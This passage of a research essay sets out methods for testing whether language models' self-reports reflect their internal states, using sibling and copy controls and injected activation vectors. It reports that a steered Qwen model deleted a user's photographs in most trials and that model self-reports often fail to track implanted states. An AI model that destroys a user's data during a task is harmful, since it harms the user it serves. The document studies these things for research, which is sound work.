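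5. Preregister the items. Choosing disagreement items requires only behaviour, so the researcher can publish the list, the rules for leaving items out and the main comparison before collecting a single self-report. Otherwise it is too easy to find some set of items on which the target wins. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%.

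6. Run all four cells, with the target and the sibling each describing both models, so that a difference in general ability cancels out. Lin gives an example of how misleading a change of model can be. Switching to a model that can process sound raised accuracy on questions about music videos by 15.1 points, but the new model kept 92% of that gain when Lin silenced the soundtrack. Most of the gain had come from using a different model. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with several trained siblings, because adding questions can't average out one unusual training run.

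7. Report the absolute scores as well as the gap, both overall and on the disagreement items. Gemma's 0.53 against 0.50 shows why, since the gap alone would suggest much better self-knowledge than the scores do. If the result is a tie, the report should give the largest advantage that the data still allow. A tie on 40 items is compatible with a large advantage on the questions where the models differ.

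### What each pattern of results permits

The table applies only if the target beats the simple baselines, every win holds up in the four-cell comparison, and every tie with a sibling is based on enough disagreement items. The second copy reads the same text as the target.

| Unrelated model, same facts | Seed variant | Fine-tuned sibling | Second copy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie | Public facts about the target are enough to explain its accuracy. |
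| Win | Tie | Tie | Tie | The advantage comes from family resemblance: models with this training generalise alike. |
| Win | Win | Tie | Tie | The advantage comes from the weights that the target shares with its fine-tuned sibling. |
| Win | Win | Win | Tie | The target's own weights hold something that helps it describe itself. This could be access to its dispositions or a description from its further training. |
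| Win | Win | Win | Win, when the researcher has altered the target's activations | The report depends on the target's current state. |
| Any | Any | Any | Win, with nothing altered | The test probably has a flaw, since the copy can recompute the same activations. |

If a tie is based on only a few disagreement items, the study can't distinguish the second or third row from the fourth. If the target loses to a sibling even after crossing, its self-description may be out of date, as happened when fine-tuning on self-reports changed the behaviour they described.

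To separate the two remaining explanations for the fourth row, the researcher can train the sibling and the target on examples of different habits, without describing the habits, and give the sibling the target's examples to study. If the target still does better, its advantage is unlikely to come from a description in its further training. Guo and colleagues came close to this design, but they did not tell the sibling that the questions were about another model.

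A distillation pair is not in the table because it answers a separate question, namely whether the description came from another model.

Even the fifth row doesn't show that the model observes its own state as a state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule would detect many alterations, and an unaltered copy could not match it, but it wouldn't monitor anything in the sense most people mean by introspection.

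### When nothing can check the answer

Researchers can't check a model's statement that it is content, or that a task bores it, against an independent measurement. If two siblings both say they are content, they may simply have learned the same sentence. But a researcher can change one of two copies, give both the same text, and see whether their reports reflect the change. The researcher knows which copy was changed and can use that as the ground truth, so the test doesn't depend on knowing whether either copy feels anything.

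Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, did this with a "pain direction". Other researchers had extracted this vector by comparing a model's activations on descriptions of pain with those on descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added it to the activations of two Qwen models and a Llama model while they did a neutral task, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. The controls were similar to those in Ferrara's earlier study and included sham runs, random vectors, and an unaltered copy that read only the altered model's words.

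The models almost never named the injected state. For the smaller models, in 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and dose, a model's report was never correct when its text-only copy's was wrong. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the vector active while the model answered made little difference at the usual dose.

The vector did affect the models. A probe distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. When the larger Qwen had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with the pain vector and in 16 to 29% with the sadness vector. A report from one of these models that nothing has changed is therefore almost no evidence about this state. These results don't show that the models were in pain and failed to report it, because the vector is named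 after the texts it came from.

Reports that follow the implanted difference also have to be specific to it. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) asked eight models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. Pushing the activations along the direction for a state moved that state's rating the right way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, but in only 9 was the rating more closely related to its own state than to any of the other three. The relationship between rating and state also hardly changed when the question was about the user. If a model rates both itself and the user as happier when it becomes more interested, its rating is not a usable report of its own happiness.

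Asking a question can also disturb the model's state. Martorell and Bianchi measured the activations before and after the question. The states measured in consecutive turns of a conversation normally correlated at about 0.50, but this fell to 0.12 after a rating question. A question about the length of the previous reply disturbed the state just as much. The ratings mostly tracked the state after the question, so a researcher who wants to know the earlier state should measure it before asking.

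A good test would give two copies the same conversation, but add a vector for calm to one and a vector for boredom to the other. It would then ask each copy about itself, the other copy and the user. Each copy should name its own state correctly, and the two self-reports should differ in the right direction, while the answers about the user should stay the same. Neither copy knows what the researcher did to the other, so each should be much less accurate about the other than about itself.

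In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a more ambitious idea, which is to train a model to report accurately on things researchers can check, then ask it about things they can't. This depends on the skill carrying over from one kind of state to another. Ferrara trained models to report injected states, and they reached 100% accuracy on new tasks in most configurations. But when tested on states that weren't in their training, the models often reported nothing or named a similar state that was.

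Implanted differences may also be easier to detect than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* tested three activation-reading tools that had worked well on models with quirks that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. None helped predict behaviour that had arisen naturally. Passing a test with implanted states shows that a model's reports can depend on such states, but a researcher would still need evidence that they do so when nothing has been implanted.
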